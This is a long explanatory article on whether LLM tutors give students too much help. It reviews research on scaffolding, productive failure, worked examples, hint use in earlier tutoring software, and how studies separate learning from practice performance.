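# Whether AI tutors give students too much help, and how that affects learning

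## What is over-scaffolding, and why might more help teach less?

Over-scaffolding is giving students more help with the thinking in a task than they need. Parents and teachers can do it, and so can LLM tutors, which are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) and used to teach. Some students paste their homework into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Others use a product with built-in teaching instructions, such as the tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy offers alongside its mathematics exercises, which is meant to guide students with questions without giving the answer. Both kinds reply within seconds, for as long as the student keeps asking. The worry is that students who get help this easily will get good marks on their exercises but be unable to do the same work alone.

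### Scaffolding, fading and the zone of proximal development

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term "scaffolding" to describe how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The term meant support that lets a child finish something "beyond his unassisted efforts", and the paper listed six things the tutor does. As Hendrick explains in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, three concern motivation: the tutor wins the child's interest, keeps the child on the task and keeps frustration down. The other three concern thinking: the tutor simplifies the task, points out the features that matter and demonstrates. A tutor can overdo any of the last three.

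A tutor also has to withdraw support as the student becomes able to work alone. This is called fading, and without it the word "scaffolding" covers more or less any help. The term has already loosened somewhat. In *Scaffolding in Complex Learning Environments*, the education writer Stephen Downes summarises a paper on how scaffolds turned into something closer to "permanent supports" when the idea moved from one adult with one child into whole classrooms, where nobody could adjust the support to each learner.

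Educators soon connected scaffolding to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with guidance from an adult or a more capable classmate. Wood and colleagues had not cited Vygotsky, but the two ideas fit together well. Help is useful for tasks inside this gap, but not for tasks students can already do alone or tasks still too hard for them even with help.

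In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues test LLM tutors on decision points from real tutoring sessions. They define over-scaffolding as reducing the cognitive demands of a task more than the situation requires. They contrast scaffolding with "pushing for rigor", in which the tutor makes the work harder, for instance by asking a student to explain a correct answer or to try a variation without support. Whether a reply is over-scaffolding depends on the situation, so the same reply can be right for one student and too much help for another.

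### One equation, five replies

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x + 2) = 21. She can already solve x + 2 = 7, but she has not seen an unknown inside a bracket. She tells the tutor that she wants x on its own and doesn't know what to do about the 3. Here are five replies the tutor might give.

| Reply | What the tutor writes | What the student still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to try | "What could you do to both sides? Try one thing and see what you get." | Everything: whether to divide by 3 or multiply out the bracket, how to do it, and whether the result is any simpler |
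| Conceptual hint | "Treat the bracket as one unknown number. Three of those make 21." | That dividing by 3 gives the value of the bracket, and then how to get from x + 2 = 7 to x |
| Near-answer hint | "Divide both sides by 3 to get x + 2 = 7. So what is 7 − 2?" | One subtraction |
| Full solution | "Divide both sides by 3: x + 2 = 7. Subtract 2: x = 5. Check: 3(5 + 2) = 21." | Nothing, unless she chooses to ask herself why each step works |
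| Restatement | "So you want x on its own, and the 3 outside the bracket is in the way." | Everything, exactly as before |

A near-answer hint leaves only a trivial step, so the student can finish without understanding. Here the new idea was that dividing by 3 isolates the bracket, and the tutor supplied it. The student types 5, which is correct, but nobody, including her, can tell from this whether she could solve 4(x − 1) = 20. A full solution gives away the same idea, but it is at least obvious that the tutor did the work.

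A tutor restates when it repeats the problem, the student's answer or an earlier explanation, in the same or different words. Restating doesn't do any of the student's thinking for her, so strictly speaking it is a different fault from over-scaffolding. It can help, for example by turning a muddled message into a clear question, but it usually gives a stuck student more to read without helping her move forward.

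A different student might need more or less help. If she couldn't solve x + 2 = 7 either, the conceptual hint would leave her with two unfamiliar steps, and telling her the first step might be about right. If she had solved twenty bracket equations last week and had just lost track of what to do next, any help beyond the prompt to try would do work she could do herself.

### The assistance dilemma

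Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on tutoring software long before LLMs, called the problem of choosing between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. *Assistance dilemma*, a short statement from the learning research centre LearnLab, describes the trade-off. With little assistance, students have to construct the knowledge themselves, but they may flounder, get frustrated and waste time. With a lot of assistance, they receive information they would never have come up with, but they may disengage or form no lasting memory of it. LearnLab's view is that neither side of the old debate between direct instruction and discovery will turn out to be simply right. The best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows, and researchers have to find it by measurement.

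An obvious rule for tutors is to give more help after a failure and less after a success, and early evidence for it looked strong. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. Children gained most from tutors who gave just enough information to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole solution and then asking the child to copy it, and Wood and Middleton called the result "disastrous". In 1978 Wood and two co-authors tested the rule on 32 children, eight for each of four teaching methods. The children whose tutors followed the rule did far better than the rest.

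A larger study did not reproduce that result. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (*What it takes to tutor*, 2025) repeated the 1978 experiment with 285 three-year-olds, randomly assigned to the four methods, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Children taught by the rule did no better on their own afterwards than children who had watched demonstrations, heard verbal instructions or received a mixture of the two. Sloppier tutoring doesn't explain the difference, since the tutors kept to their assigned method 68.9% of the time, against 70% in the original. The 1978 experiment had only eight children per group, so its effect may well have been due to chance.

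It is unclear how much this matters for algebra students. Nienke Smit suggested to Hendrick that three-year-olds may lack the sustained attention that this kind of tutoring needs, and older students have more of it. But a software designer who programs "wrong answer, bigger hint" can no longer cite the 1978 study as proof that the rule works. Well before the replication, Wood himself had doubts about when a tutor should step in. Hendrick quotes him as writing, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore."

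### The case for withholding help

One argument is that students remember a method better when they have to recall it themselves. The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but improve later memory, such as spreading practice over days or recalling a method instead of rereading it. A student who has to recall the step "divide both sides by 3" practices what a test will require, while a student who reads it in a hint does not. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) argue for strong guidance in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, but even they quote a warning that large amounts of guidance can produce very good performance during practice and impair performance later.

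Another argument, made by mathematics educators, is that much of students' understanding comes from "productive struggle", meaning effort on a problem that is hard but within reach. The most developed version of this idea is productive failure, a teaching method in which students first attempt a problem whose solution they have not learned, usually fail, and then receive full instruction. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 ninth-graders in Singapore learning about standard deviation. Some students spent forty minutes in groups trying to invent a formula for which of three football strikers had scored most consistently over twenty seasons. The researchers had given the three players matching averages and ranges, so those measures could not separate them. Each group produced about six solutions, but none found the standard formula. The teacher then compared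 their attempts and taught it. The other students had the same teacher and the same number of lessons, but learned the formula before working on the striker problem.

On a test the next day, the students who had struggled first did better on questions about why the formula works and on problems that needed the idea in a new form, and no worse on plain calculation. The study assigned whole classes rather than individual students, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. However, Kapur and Roll summarise a meta-analysis of 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants that also found an advantage in concepts and transfer, of 0.36 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile. Kapur co-wrote the meta-analysis and is the method's main proponent.

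Students in these experiments always got the full explanation in the end, so the experiments support delaying help but provide little evidence about refusing it. The benefits were larger from secondary school onwards. Kapur and Roll report no advantage for procedural fluency, which in one of their examples means manipulating algebraic variables. If the aim is just to get students solving equations like 3(x + 2) = 21 quickly and correctly, the research on productive failure gives no reason to make them struggle first.

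It is also unclear whether supporting students while they struggle with a problem harms their learning. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 118 comparisons of ways to prepare students for a lesson, found no significant difference in later learning between students who attempted the problem with scaffolding and those who attempted it without (−0.08 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.04).

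### The case for giving it

Cognitive load theory holds that learning depends on working memory, the small store in which people consciously process information. Kirschner and colleagues put its capacity for new items at about seven, or perhaps as few as four, and suspect that people can work on only two or three at once. People lose almost everything in it within thirty seconds unless they rehearse it. These limits don't apply to material already in long-term memory. A practised student sees 3(x + 2) = 21 as "three of something make 21", which leaves working memory free. A beginner has to hold the equation, the goal, the possible moves and the result of each, and this search uses up the capacity that learning needs. Kirschner and colleagues say that people can even search for solutions successfully and learn nothing. With this equation, a student can try x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, find that 5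 works, and know no more about brackets than before.

The main evidence against the idea that more help teaches less is the worked-example effect. In experiments from the 1980s, algebra students who studied worked solutions learned more than students who solved equivalent problems themselves, and later studies found the same with many other learners and subjects. This is a serious objection because a worked example is as much help as a tutor can give, and for beginners it seems to teach more than solving the problem. According to cognitive load theory, an example removes the need to search for a solution and directs attention to how one step leads to the next.

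The effect shrinks, vanishes and then reverses as students gain knowledge, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect. For a student who could produce the solution herself, reading it is redundant, and she learns more by solving the problem.

### What each side predicts

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the studies compared. The worked-example experiments compared studying examples with solving problems without them. The productive-failure studies gave every student the lesson and varied whether it came before or after problem solving. Both sets of studies support giving beginners a full explanation at some point. Researchers still disagree about whether a beginner's attempts before the explanation are wasted effort or useful preparation, and the answer may depend on the goal.

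Under load theory, the beginner with 3(x + 2) = 21 should see the full solution straight away, followed by a similar equation. Under productive failure, she should get the prompt to try and then the full solution, if the teacher wants her to understand why the bracket behaves as one number. Under both load theory and desirable difficulties, a student who has solved dozens of these should do it herself, with the prompt at most. Productive failure has little to add for her because the concept isn't new.

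Neither camp offers much support for the near-answer hint. It cuts the student's struggle short and, unlike a useful worked example, moves her attention from the reasoning to a subtraction she could do years ago.

Students are poor judges of how much guidance they need. Kirschner and colleagues describe reviews by Richard Clark, a co-author, which found that less able learners who chose less guided courses tended to enjoy them but learn less. More able learners who chose highly structured courses liked them but achieved less than they would have in less structured ones, perhaps because they expected to succeed with little effort. In some of the experiments Clark reviewed, weaker students who received little guidance scored lower after instruction than before it.

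With a chatbot, the student largely decides how much help to take. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, apply an older distinction between instrumental help-seeking, or asking for just enough to carry on, and executive help-seeking, or asking for the answer to get the task done. A student who ignores a human tutor's question and demands the answer risks seeming rude, but a student using a chatbot doesn't have that worry. Chatbots also tend to give the answer, because developers train language models to be helpful by answering what people ask. Zhang and colleagues found that models given only a plain instruction to tutor well often over-scaffolded and rarely made the work harder for students who were ready for it.

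## How can a study tell learning from better practice scores?

The student who typed 5 after a near-answer hint got her equation right. A study that counted correct answers during practice would credit her tutor with a success, and tutors that did more of the work would score higher. To find out what she learned, researchers have to test her later without the tutor.

### Performance and learning

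Psychologists use "performance" for what people can do during practice or just after it, and "learning" for changes that last and carry over to new situations. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which one improved without the other. Sometimes learning doesn't show in performance at first. In a 1930 experiment, rats that explored a maze for ten days without a reward made as many errors as rats that were never rewarded. When the experimenters began putting food at the end on day 11, the first group's errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had always found food there.

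The worry about tutors is the reverse, that students will do well in practice but learn little. In one experiment, people practised calculating the volumes of four shapes. Those who finished all the problems on one shape before starting the next solved more during practice than those who got the shapes in mixed order, but a week later the mixed group did better. In another experiment, which is closer to tutoring, people learned to track a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later it did worse than the unguided group, and no better than people who had only watched.

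Bjork's explanation is that a memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength is how well it is connected to everything else the person knows. Practice adds less to storage strength when retrieval strength is already high. On this theory, a hint temporarily raises retrieval strength, so the practice that follows adds less to storage strength.

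Most of these experiments used word lists, arm movements and similar tasks, and none involved a chatbot. But studies of AI help have found a similar gap. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with an AI assistant and 100 played without one. The assisted players finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the others. Once they lost the assistant, their lead shrank to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. Players who scored higher with the assistant also tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31), so assisted scores were a misleading guide to who could play well alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a smaller gap for logic puzzles. Practice scores overestimated the later unaided speed of people who had used AI by 0.22 correct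 answers a minute, and underestimated everyone else's by 0.15.

### Measuring what students can do alone

The basic measure is an unaided posttest, which students take without the tutor after they finish practicing. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to work on fractions with or without an assistant that already had every solution. Both groups then had to solve the same problems alone. As *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) explains, random assignment evens out, on average, what the groups knew beforehand. A difference in their posttest scores can therefore be taken as a difference in learning.

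A study can estimate both how earlier help changes later independent work and how much having the tool adds after practice, if it also randomises who has the tool during the test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which is about people using AI to check claims, treats these as two separate quantities. The second is relevant to the objection that a test without a chatbot is artificial because students will have chatbots for the rest of their lives. Which quantity matters more depends on the skill. For equations with brackets, which students need for later algebra, it is mostly the first.

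Many studies also give a pretest and report the gain, which means little without a comparison group. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports a Carnegie Mellon experiment on Socratic tutoring in which scores on one type of problem rose from 15% to 64%, although the session never taught that type. Scores rose about equally in all four groups, including one that had seen only the correct answers to its practice problems. Some of this rise may not be learning, because the experiment admitted only people who got the pretest question wrong, and a few of them would probably have done better on a second try anyway.

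The study method that does best on an immediate test can do worse on a later one. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which one group studied a list of 40 words five times and another studied it once and then tried to recall it four times. Five minutes later the first group remembered far more, but after a week the second group did. Delayed tests of AI help have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises two of them. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations (SD) among 211 participants, and most of the gain remained a week later. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

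The choice of questions matters as much as when the test is given. For a student who has practised 3(x + 2) = 21, a near-transfer question is 4(x − 1) = 20. A far-transfer question needs the skill in a different form, such as "Three friends each buy a ticket and a £2 drink and pay £21 in total. How much does each ticket cost?" The benefit of productive failure would not have shown up on a test of plain calculation alone. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British classroom trial of Google's teaching model LearnLM, went further and measured whether students succeeded on the next topic in the course.

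Asking students how much they learned is easy, but it mostly measures how practice felt. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study in which people learned to recognise painters' styles better when the painters came in mixed order. Even after taking the test, most of them said that seeing one painter at a time had helped more. In another study, people's predictions of how many word pairs they would remember were the same whether the test was immediate, a day later or a week later. The mismatch was milder among the Carnegie Mellon participants. Those who got explanations or tutoring felt better prepared than those who saw only correct answers, but did not score reliably higher.

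Few studies of LLM tutors use these measures. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies from 2022 to August 2026. Of these, 76 had some evidence on the quality of the teaching, 10 measured learning in real students, and one met the reviewers' strict standard for transfer or delayed retention. Some of the others weren't meant to measure learning, such as those that built models of what a student knows. But of the 34 that reported some outcome for the learner or the task, only those 10 measured learning.

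### An invented example

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns students to two versions of a tutor, one that gives a lot of help and one that gives little. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Pretest | Practice, with the tutor | Unaided posttest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy help | 30% | 80% | 50% | 20 points |
| Light help | 30% | 60% | 58% | 28 points |

To compare results across different tests, researchers convert them to an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect of heavy help on posttest scores is (50 − 58) / 20 = −0.40 SD. The average student in the heavy-help group would score at about the 34th percentile of the other group. Yet during practice the heavily helped students scored 20 points higher, an effect of +1.0 SD if the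 practice scores had the same standard deviation.

The heavily helped students did learn something, since their scores rose from 30% to 50%. When a study reports that a tutor "harmed" learning, it usually means that students learned less than they would have with the alternative, so the choice of alternative matters a lot. If the researcher had compared heavy help with no practice, and the students without practice had scored 35%, the same tutor would have had an effect of +0.75 SD.

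The effect size also depends on who took part. Among students of very similar ability, the standard deviation might be 10 points, and the same 8-point gap would be −0.80 SD. Small groups leave a lot of uncertainty about the gap. With 50 students in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −16 points to almost zero.

### What can mislead

Unequal practice time is probably the most common problem. The invented groups did the same problems, but suppose the heavily helped students finished in 20 minutes and the others took 40. Heavy help then produced one point of gain per minute and light help 0.7. Neither the total gain nor the gain per minute settles which is better, because nobody knows whether the heavily helped students would have gained another 20 points in a second 20 minutes. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment the Socratic group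 practised for 13.3 minutes and the other groups for about 7, and Asher and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the others would have caught up by doing more problems in the extra time. *StudentBench* (2026) avoids this by giving all students one hour to prepare for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. The drawback of matching time is that the results don't count any time a tutor saves as a benefit.

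A test can be too easy to show improvement. In *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026), trainee tutors took short lessons on teaching skills. In three of the lessons, they already scored between 0.92 and 0.98 out of 1 on the pretest, and they gained about 2% or less. In another lesson, their scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87. The first three lessons may have taught just as well, but the scores had little room to rise.

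A test can also be too close to the practice. If the posttest repeats 3(x + 2) = 21 from practice, a student can get it right just by remembering the answer, 5, and students whose tutors gave them the most answers have the most answers to remember. An AI tutor that has seen the test could also teach to it, so the StudentBench researchers kept the posttest from their AI tutors and told the tutors not to speculate about its content.

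Schools often find it easier to give a tutor to whole classes than to individual students. Students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores tend to be similar. Thirty students from one class therefore provide less information than thirty from different classes. The Turkish school experiment, in which a plain chatbot raised practice scores and lowered exam scores, assigned chatbots by class. Its main analysis has 2,848 observations, but when *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) compares the experiment's two chatbots on the unaided exam, the statistical test has only 43 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence.

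Results also depend on whether students used the tutor. School trials usually compare everyone who got access with everyone who didn't, which researchers call an intention-to-treat comparison. This is the right comparison for a headteacher deciding whether to buy the product, but it can reveal little about the effect on students who use it. If a fifth of students use a tutor and gain 0.30 SD, and the rest ignore it and gain nothing, the average effect of access is 0.06 SD. Dividing 0.06 by one fifth gives the effect on users, but only if access did nothing for everyone else. It doesn't show what would happen if a teacher made the other students use the tutor. Use was low in a two-year trial of Khan Academy's tutor, where the median student sent it messages on only a third of practice days.

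Comparing students who use AI with those who don't can mislead, because weaker students may ask for more help. In the logic-puzzle study, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute alone, against 3.86 for people who had never asked. The study also varied the price of help at random, which removes this problem, and the evidence that AI reduced learning was weaker. People without AI improved by 1.95 items a minute and people with cheap AI by 1.32, a gap that could plausibly be chance (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). Similarly, some studies find that students who ask a chatbot for explanations learn more than students who ask it for answers, but the students who ask for explanations may be more motivated.

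Finally, tutors differ in many ways at once. The Carnegie Mellon Socratic tutor made people try again after an error, broke the problem into smaller questions, responded to their particular mistake and used an encouraging tone. The experiment tested these features together, so it cannot show which ones caused the result.

### What simulated students can show

Trials with real students are slow and expensive, so many researchers use simulated students, which are language models that play the learner. Simulated students are good for comparing how tutors behave under identical conditions. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had a small language model write out its reasoning on a problem, then showed this reasoning to a "teacher" 50 characters at a time. At each point the teacher could wait or step in with a message. Four language models played the teacher, and so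 did 50 people, who saw the same reasoning on a set of 30 brain teasers. The student therefore could not be the reason if one teacher stepped in earlier or revealed more. A researcher can't do this with real students, who wouldn't make the same mistake in the same words with each tutor.

Simulated students cannot show whether a person would learn. Teo and colleagues also tested whether help on one problem carried over to a related one, and accuracy changed by only −4 to +4 percentage points, depending on the subject. But their simulated student was a language model, which did not learn the way a person does. They put a record of the first problem into its prompt and asked it to solve the second. The result is therefore very little evidence of what a fourteen-year-old would remember days later.

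Simulated students also don't behave much like real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models predict the student's next message in about 1,900 real maths tutoring chats. Models that were only prompted to act like a student answered correctly too often. When the real student had made a mistake, these models made the same mistake at most 3% of the time. Even a model given a summary of the student's behaviour in that chat did so only 19% of the time. One prompted model averaged 11 words a message, while the real students averaged 4. Smaller models trained on real chats matched the students' style much more closely, but still reproduced their mistakes less than 10% of the time.

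These faults tend to make the tutor look better than it is. A simulated student that already has the answer can give confused replies and then appear to understand after any hint. If a similar model grades the conversation, it may be biased toward the simulation's replies. Adak and colleagues list both problems as hazards of the method, and point out that a simulation good enough to rank questions by difficulty may be useless for judging a Socratic tutor. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend that developers test any educational AI tool on real students before deploying it widely.

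## What did earlier tutoring software show about hints?

Long before LLMs existed, schools used software that gave hints, called intelligent tutoring systems. Studies of these systems supply most of the controlled evidence on how hints affect real students. Developers wrote the rules for solving each kind of problem by hand, so the programs could help with far fewer things than an LLM can. But every student who got stuck on the same step saw the same hints.

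### How a rule-based tutor helps

The Cognitive Tutors, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, are among the best-known examples of earlier tutoring software. Baker, Corbett and colleagues estimated in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004) that about 5% of American middle and high schools were using them for algebra or geometry. The student enters one step of a problem at a time, and the software checks each step against its rules. If she turns 3(x + 2) = 21 into 3x + 2 = 21, she finds out before she bases more steps on the mistake. The software also uses the steps she gets right on the first try to estimate which skills she has, and chooses her next exercises accordingly.

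When she is stuck, she can click for a hint, and then for a more specific one. For this equation the hints might be "What is the bracket multiplied by?", then "You can undo a multiplication by dividing both sides", then "Divide both sides by 3 and enter x + 2 = 7". The last one, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer to the step, so she only has to copy it. Designers chose this graded sequence partly because students had overused an earlier feature that gave them the answer on demand.

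### Clicking through to the answer

Students soon worked out that they could click straight through to the last hint. *The Help Tutor*, by Roll, Aleven and McLaren, cites a 2006 analysis in which 30% of students' actions were help requests made too quickly for them to have read the hints in between. But Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found in 2000 that students often didn't ask for a hint even after several errors. In a 2004 study, Aleven and three colleagues classed 72% of student actions as unproductive help-seeking, though that figure depends heavily on what they counted as unproductive. Roll and colleagues think some of this behavior comes from mistaken beliefs, such as that only weak people ask for help or that making an error is better than taking a hint.

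Clicking through hints is one form of what Baker and colleagues call "gaming the system", or getting correct answers by exploiting the software's help and feedback instead of thinking about the material. Another form is entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the software accepts one. Both closely resemble executive help-seeking, which the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall distinguished from instrumental help-seeking in 1981.

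To find out whether gaming affects learning, Baker and colleagues watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in five classes, use a Cognitive Tutor to learn to draw scatterplots. Two observers made 563 observations of 20 seconds each, in an order fixed beforehand so that dramatic behaviour wouldn't draw their attention. The students spent only 3% of the time gaming, and 24% of them did it at least once.

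Even so, gaming was the only off-task behaviour that correlated significantly with posttest scores. The correlation was −0.38, about as strong as the posttest's correlation with general achievement (0.36) or pretest scores (0.32). Students spent 11% of the time chatting with classmates, and the correlation between chatting and posttest scores was a non-significant −0.19. The eight students who gamed most averaged 44% on the posttest, compared with 78% for students the observers never saw gaming.

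Much of that gap could reflect what the students knew beforehand, since the eight gamers had averaged 8% on the pretest and the others 49%. Baker and colleagues compared the eight with 24 non-gamers who had equally low pretest scores. The non-gamers averaged 68% on the posttest, 24 points higher than the gamers, but with only eight gamers the difference could still be chance (p = 0.10).

The study also can't show that gaming caused the lower scores. Students may game on exactly the steps they find hardest, or gaming may be a sign that a student cares more about finishing than understanding, in which case stopping the gaming might not help. Boredom is a less likely explanation, because frequent gamers were off task in other ways about as often as everyone else (15% of the time, compared with 14%).

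Some designers responded by removing the bottom-out hint or adding a delay before each new hint. Baker and colleagues warned that this could start an arms race with students and hurt the majority who use hints sensibly. Another approach was to teach students to use help better. In *Help Helps, but only so Much*, Aleven, Roll and colleagues describe a program that commented on students' help-seeking while they worked. In a classroom study, it made them use hints more deliberately.

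### When the last hint teaches something

A student who clicks through to the last hint may just want the answer, or she may want to see how the step works. If she has no idea how to start, this "bottom-out" hint can serve as a small worked example. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, tried to tell the two cases apart by estimating how long students thought about the hint.

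They used logs from 39 students working with a geometry tutor. The logs record when a student acts but not what she is thinking about, so the researchers estimated two quantities:

- Thinking time is the time between seeing the bottom-out hint and entering the answer, minus the time it takes to type.
- Reflection time is how much longer the student takes over the next step than she usually takes after a step she did without a bottom-out hint.

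Suppose (with invented numbers) that a student typically enters the answer 9 seconds after the hint, including 1 second of typing, and then takes 7 seconds over the next step instead of her usual 5. Her hint time is the 8 seconds before typing plus the 2 extra seconds on the next step, or 10 seconds. Shih and colleagues used each student's median times so that one long pause wouldn't distort the result.

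Students with longer hint times learned more. Among the 18 students who used the ordinary tutor and had enough data, the correlation between hint time and learning gain was 0.48. In a second group, which had to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem, it was 0.41. Total time on the task predicted gains much less well (0.23 in the first group). Hint time had almost no correlation with pretest scores, so it didn't just reflect who already knew geometry.

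The samples are small, and nobody randomly assigned students to think longer. Students who stop to think about a hint may learn more because they are more conscientious in general. Requiring students to name theorems also did not, on average, lengthen their hint times. Still, the study is a good reason not to count every request for the answer as misuse, since Baker's gamers and Shih's reflective students might click the same buttons in the same order and differ only in what they did in the next ten seconds.

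### Hints on request or after every error

If students are bad at asking for help, the software could decide when to give it. In 1982, Burton and Brown warned that every time a computer coach tells a student something, "it is robbing him of the opportunity to discover it for himself". But in a 2006 study, Murray and VanLehn found that unrequested help was more effective for some students and could save time when a student was floundering.

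In *Hints*, Razzaq and Heffernan compared giving students hints on request with showing a hint automatically after each error. They tested 72 eighth-graders on ASSISTments, a web-based mathematics tutor from Massachusetts. Each problem had three to five hints, the last of which gave the answer. Every student practised one algebra topic under each policy, in random order. The 61 students who completed both parts gained 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and 4.1 points with automatic hints, an effect of 0.35 SD.

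Making students ask for hints helped those who asked for many, while the two policies did about equally well for those who asked for few. Students who often reached the bottom-out hint gained less than the others under both policies. They gained 11 points when they had to ask and lost about one point when hints appeared automatically.

The experiment is weak evidence for letting students decide when to get hints. It lasted one class period, the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.74, and the students had used hints on request all year, so the automatic ones may have confused them. The automatic policy was also crude because it treated a typing slip the same as a complete misunderstanding, much like the "wrong answer, bigger hint" rule that failed to replicate with three-year-olds. A tutor that could distinguish the two might do better.

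### Worked examples against tutored problems

Early experiments compared worked examples with unaided problem solving. A series of studies with school chemistry students instead compared them with step-by-step tutoring, which is a tougher comparison.

In *When is it best to learn with all worked examples?*, McLaren and Isotani (2011) assigned 145 high school students to study only worked examples, solve only tutored problems, or alternate between the two. All three groups learned about the same amount, but the examples-only group finished significantly faster. McLaren and Isotani had expected alternating to work best.

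*The efficiency of worked examples compared to erroneous examples* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2016) reports two more classroom experiments, which added untutored problems and erroneous examples (solutions containing a mistake). Test scores again didn't differ, but students who studied correct worked examples needed 46–68% less time than the other groups in one experiment and 48–69% less in the other.

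The students who received the most help learned as much as the rest in about half the time or less. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more help means less learning. But the studies don't show that examples teach more, or what students would have learned with the time they saved.

Worked examples lost their advantage in test scores when they were compared with a tutor. LearnLab's *Worked example principle* suggests this may be because tutored students make their own examples by clicking through to the bottom-out hint. A beginner using a tutor can thus get nearly the same material as the examples group, but more slowly.

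A tutor can also include worked examples and fade them step by step. It shows a complete solution first, then one with a step missing, then one with several missing, until the student does all the work. Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues, in *The worked-example effect*, added faded examples to a standard Cognitive Tutor and found that students reached comparable skill in less time. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving*, had the software fade the steps according to each student's progress. In both a laboratory and a classroom experiment, students learned more than when the steps were removed on a fixed schedule.

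Fading is supposed to work because examples help students less as they improve, which is known as the expertise reversal effect. The usual evidence comes from studies such as Kalyuga et al.'s, which trained mechanical trade apprentices. Inexperienced apprentices did better on later tests, and reported less mental effort, after studying worked examples than after solving problems. Once they had more experience, the examples became redundant and solving problems worked better. The effect has support well beyond one trade. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews research on it going back to the mid-1990s, and *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain post for teachers, draws on a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and others of 60 studies with almost 6,000 learners.

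*Exploring the assistance dilemma* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2014) compared four kinds of chemistry lesson material for 179 students recruited from two American high schools. The researchers expected worked examples and tutored problems to suit students with less prior knowledge, and erroneous examples and untutored problems to suit those with more. Instead, worked examples were the most efficient for both groups, possibly because even the stronger students were still fairly new to the topic. A tutor that cuts its help as soon as a student shows some knowledge may therefore be doing so too early.

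### Does finer guidance help more?

Tutoring software can tell students whether their final answer is right, give hints on individual steps, or discuss the reasoning behind each step. Researchers long assumed that students would learn more as the help became more detailed, an idea Kurt VanLehn calls the interaction granularity hypothesis. It is plausible because a student who knows which step is wrong has less reasoning to search through for the mistake than one who knows only that the final answer is wrong.

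In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, VanLehn (2011) reviews experiments that tested this. The table shows the average effect of each kind of tutoring compared with no tutoring.

| Kind of tutoring | Where the student gets feedback and hints | Number of comparisons | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | On the final answer | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based | On each step | 28 | 0.76 |
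| Substep-based | On the reasoning within a step, through typed dialogue | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human tutor | At any point | 10 | 0.79 |

Moving from answers to steps more than doubled the effect. The rows come from different experiments with different tests and students, so the apparent halving of the effect from steps to substeps is misleading. In eleven experiments that compared the two directly, substep-based tutors had an average advantage of 0.16 SD over step-based tutors, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. In ten direct comparisons, human tutors outperformed step-based software by an average of 0.21 SD, and three of the differences were reliable. VanLehn concluded that learning rises until the tutor responds to each step and then levels off, which he calls the interaction plateau.

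When a student made a conceptual error, the standard version of Andes, a physics tutor, displayed a text of about 300 words. Another version, Andes-Atlas, taught the same content through a dialogue, with questions such as "Acceleration is change in what over time?" In a first study, the dialogue did better than the text, but the researchers hadn't properly matched the content of the two. In three later studies, the dialogue did no better than the text twice and slightly worse once. Those studies had 26, 21 and 12 students, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

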